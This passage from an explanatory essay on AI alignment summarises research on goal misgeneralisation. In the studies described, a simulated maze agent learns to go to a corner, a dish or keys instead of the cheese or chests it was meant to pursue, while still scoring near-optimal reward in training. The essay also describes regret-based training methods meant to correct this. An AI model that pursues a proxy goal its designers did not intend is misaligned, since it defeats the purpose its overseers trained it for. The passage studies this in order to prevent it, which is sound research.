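Larger experiments come from research on goal misgeneralisation, which happens when an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal its designers didn't intend. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, study a simulated mouse that earns a reward for reaching cheese in a maze. The cheese is in the top-left corner in nearly all training mazes, so the mouse may learn to go to the corner rather than to the cheese. Going to the corner earns the same reward until the cheese is somewhere else.

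Each maze is an environment, and the mix of training mazes serves as a prior. Standard training optimises for average reward over this mix. Regret-based training searches for mazes where the mouse falls furthest short of the best possible reward, and trains it on those.

The mouse can see the whole maze, so a single policy can be optimal in every maze. The minimax regret is therefore zero, and a policy that achieves it also has the highest possible average reward. Training nearly always stops short of this optimum, and the criteria differ only when it does.

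Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the cheese is away from the corner in a fraction α of training mazes. A mouse that always goes to the corner gets an average reward at most α below the best possible. If training accepts any policy whose average reward is within ε of the best, it may accept this one when α is no larger than ε. For example, if α and ε are both 0.01, the mouse could pass training and then fail in nearly every maze where the cheese is not in the corner.

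Dividing by the prior weight doesn't help, because ε/α is no limit at all once α is as small as ε.

A policy within ε of the minimax regret has a regret of at most ε in every maze, so its average regret is at most ε on any mix of mazes, however different from the training mix. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that any policy within ε of the best average on every possible mix must be within ε of the minimax regret.

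The guarantee weakens if the agent can't see which environment it is in, as in most of the problems discussed so far. If the class also includes a problem like the earlier two-environment trap, with a minimax regret of 0.5, a minimax policy can have a regret of 0.5 even in mazes it could have solved perfectly. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that refining minimax regret, along the lines Michael Beukman and colleagues proposed in 2024, could fix this.

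### How rare can the telling mazes be?

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the theory in three kinds of maze. The second uses a dish instead of the corner, and the cheese is usually on the dish in training but elsewhere in the test. In the third, the mouse has to collect keys to open chests and is rewarded only for the chests. Collecting every key makes sense in training, where mazes usually have 3 keys and 10 chests, but wastes time in the test, where they have 10 keys and 3 chests.

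The share of training mazes that reveal the difference between the two goals ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. Standard training drew mazes at random from this mix. The regret-based methods also stored up to 4,096 mazes where the mouse's estimated regret was highest and trained it on those. One method, prioritised level replay, could store only mazes the generator had produced. Another, ACCEL, also stored altered copies, for example with a wall moved. In the main experiments, these alterations couldn't move the cheese out of the corner.

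With standard training, the mouse pursued the wrong goal in the corner and key tasks unless about 10 per cent of mazes were revealing. In the dish task, the threshold was about 1 per cent. The mouse still performed well in ordinary mazes, and in the test mazes it went efficiently to the corner or the dish, so it could still navigate. In the corner task, every regret-based method led to the right goal when only 1 per cent of mazes were revealing. ACCEL with exact regrets succeeded in all three tasks at every nonzero share of revealing mazes tested, down to 1 in 100,000.

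Regret-based training took about twice as long per run, because the program also had to try out mazes before storing them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues gave standard training more time in the dish task, running it for 1.5 billion steps instead of 200 million. It gradually overcame the problem when 1 maze in 1,000 was revealing, but at lower shares it still did worse than most regret-based methods had after 200 million steps.

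The theorem about average reward shows that a misguided policy can pass training, but not whether training will produce one. That depends partly on how the mouse's input represents the maze. In the standard dish task, six layers of the input showed the dish's position and only one showed the cheese's. When each had one layer, standard training was fairly robust even with few revealing mazes, but adding layers for the dish made it much less robust. If two policies have almost the same average reward, details like this can determine which one the network learns.

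### When the regret estimates are wrong

Choosing mazes by regret requires knowing the best possible reward in each one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues could calculate it exactly, using a shortest-path algorithm for the cheese mazes and a search through 21,600 collection orders for each key maze. When they did not use this calculation, they substituted the highest reward the mouse had earned in that maze.

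This estimate failed badly in the key task. A mouse rarely earns a high reward by luck in a maze with only three chests, so its best result so far tends to underestimate the highest reward possible. The estimated regret was therefore too low in the mazes that would have corrected the mouse's behavior. ACCEL with these estimates did worse than standard training, and its flexibility probably hurt it further by filling the store with copies of the wrong mazes.

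The methods also need some way to reach revealing mazes. When the generator produced none, replay had none to store, and ACCEL's usual alterations couldn't create any. A version of ACCEL that could move the cheese anywhere still prevented the problem, but its designers had to know that the cheese's position was worth varying.

Training failed altogether when raw reward replaced regret. The program then stored the mazes where the mouse earned the least, which corresponds to the maximin value. In the corner task, for most training mixes, about 80 per cent of the stored mazes had cheese the mouse could not reach, compared with about 18 per cent of ordinary training mazes. The mouse got almost no reward to learn from and did badly even in ordinary mazes. Regret-based training quickly removed unsolvable mazes from its store because every policy has zero regret in them.

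Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, report that current approximations of regret fail to identify challenging environments, and that the problem gets worse as environments grow. Their new measure, Maximised Negative Advantage, identified these environments better and outperformed earlier approximations. They measured how well agents performed but didn't test for wrong goals.

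*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) notes that exact regret is intractable in complex environments because it requires the optimal policy. It instead selects environments by learnability, favouring those the agent solves some of the time. This may be a poor way to correct a wrong goal. A mouse that always goes to the corner never finds cheese placed well away from its path, so a maze with cheese there has high regret but would score low for learnability. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that nobody had studied goal misgeneralisation under this kind of training.

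### From small tasks to capable systems

Small tasks are useful because researchers can calculate the right answer. In the mazes, they knew both goals, knew which mazes distinguished them, and could measure how far the agent fell short of the optimum. This let them show that an agent can earn nearly the highest average reward in training while pursuing the wrong goal. A more capable system could have the same problem if its training situations rarely distinguish the intended goal from another.

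Conclusions about the remedy are harder to draw. Regret-based training needs a simulator that can produce the revealing situations and a reward that is correct in them. For a system that writes software or gives medical advice, designers may not know which situations those are, and the reward may be least reliable in unusual cases. The theorem covers only the environments the designers allow for, so its guarantee doesn't apply in situations the simulator can't represent.

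Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect the approach to improve as AI advances, because more capable systems should be better at finding situations where an agent has high regret. The results with more flexible methods support this when regret is estimated accurately. The key task and the findings of Mead and colleagues cast doubt on it, because regret is harder to estimate in larger environments and a stronger search can exploit errors in the estimates.

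The evidence on infra-Bayesian agents is even more limited. The tests cover single-step decisions with a few outcomes and a few hypotheses that the researchers wrote by hand. A capable system would have to form its own hypotheses and plan over many steps. Aryal and colleagues list continuous states, large hypothesis classes and learned approximations as open problems, and say work on multi-step decisions has begun.
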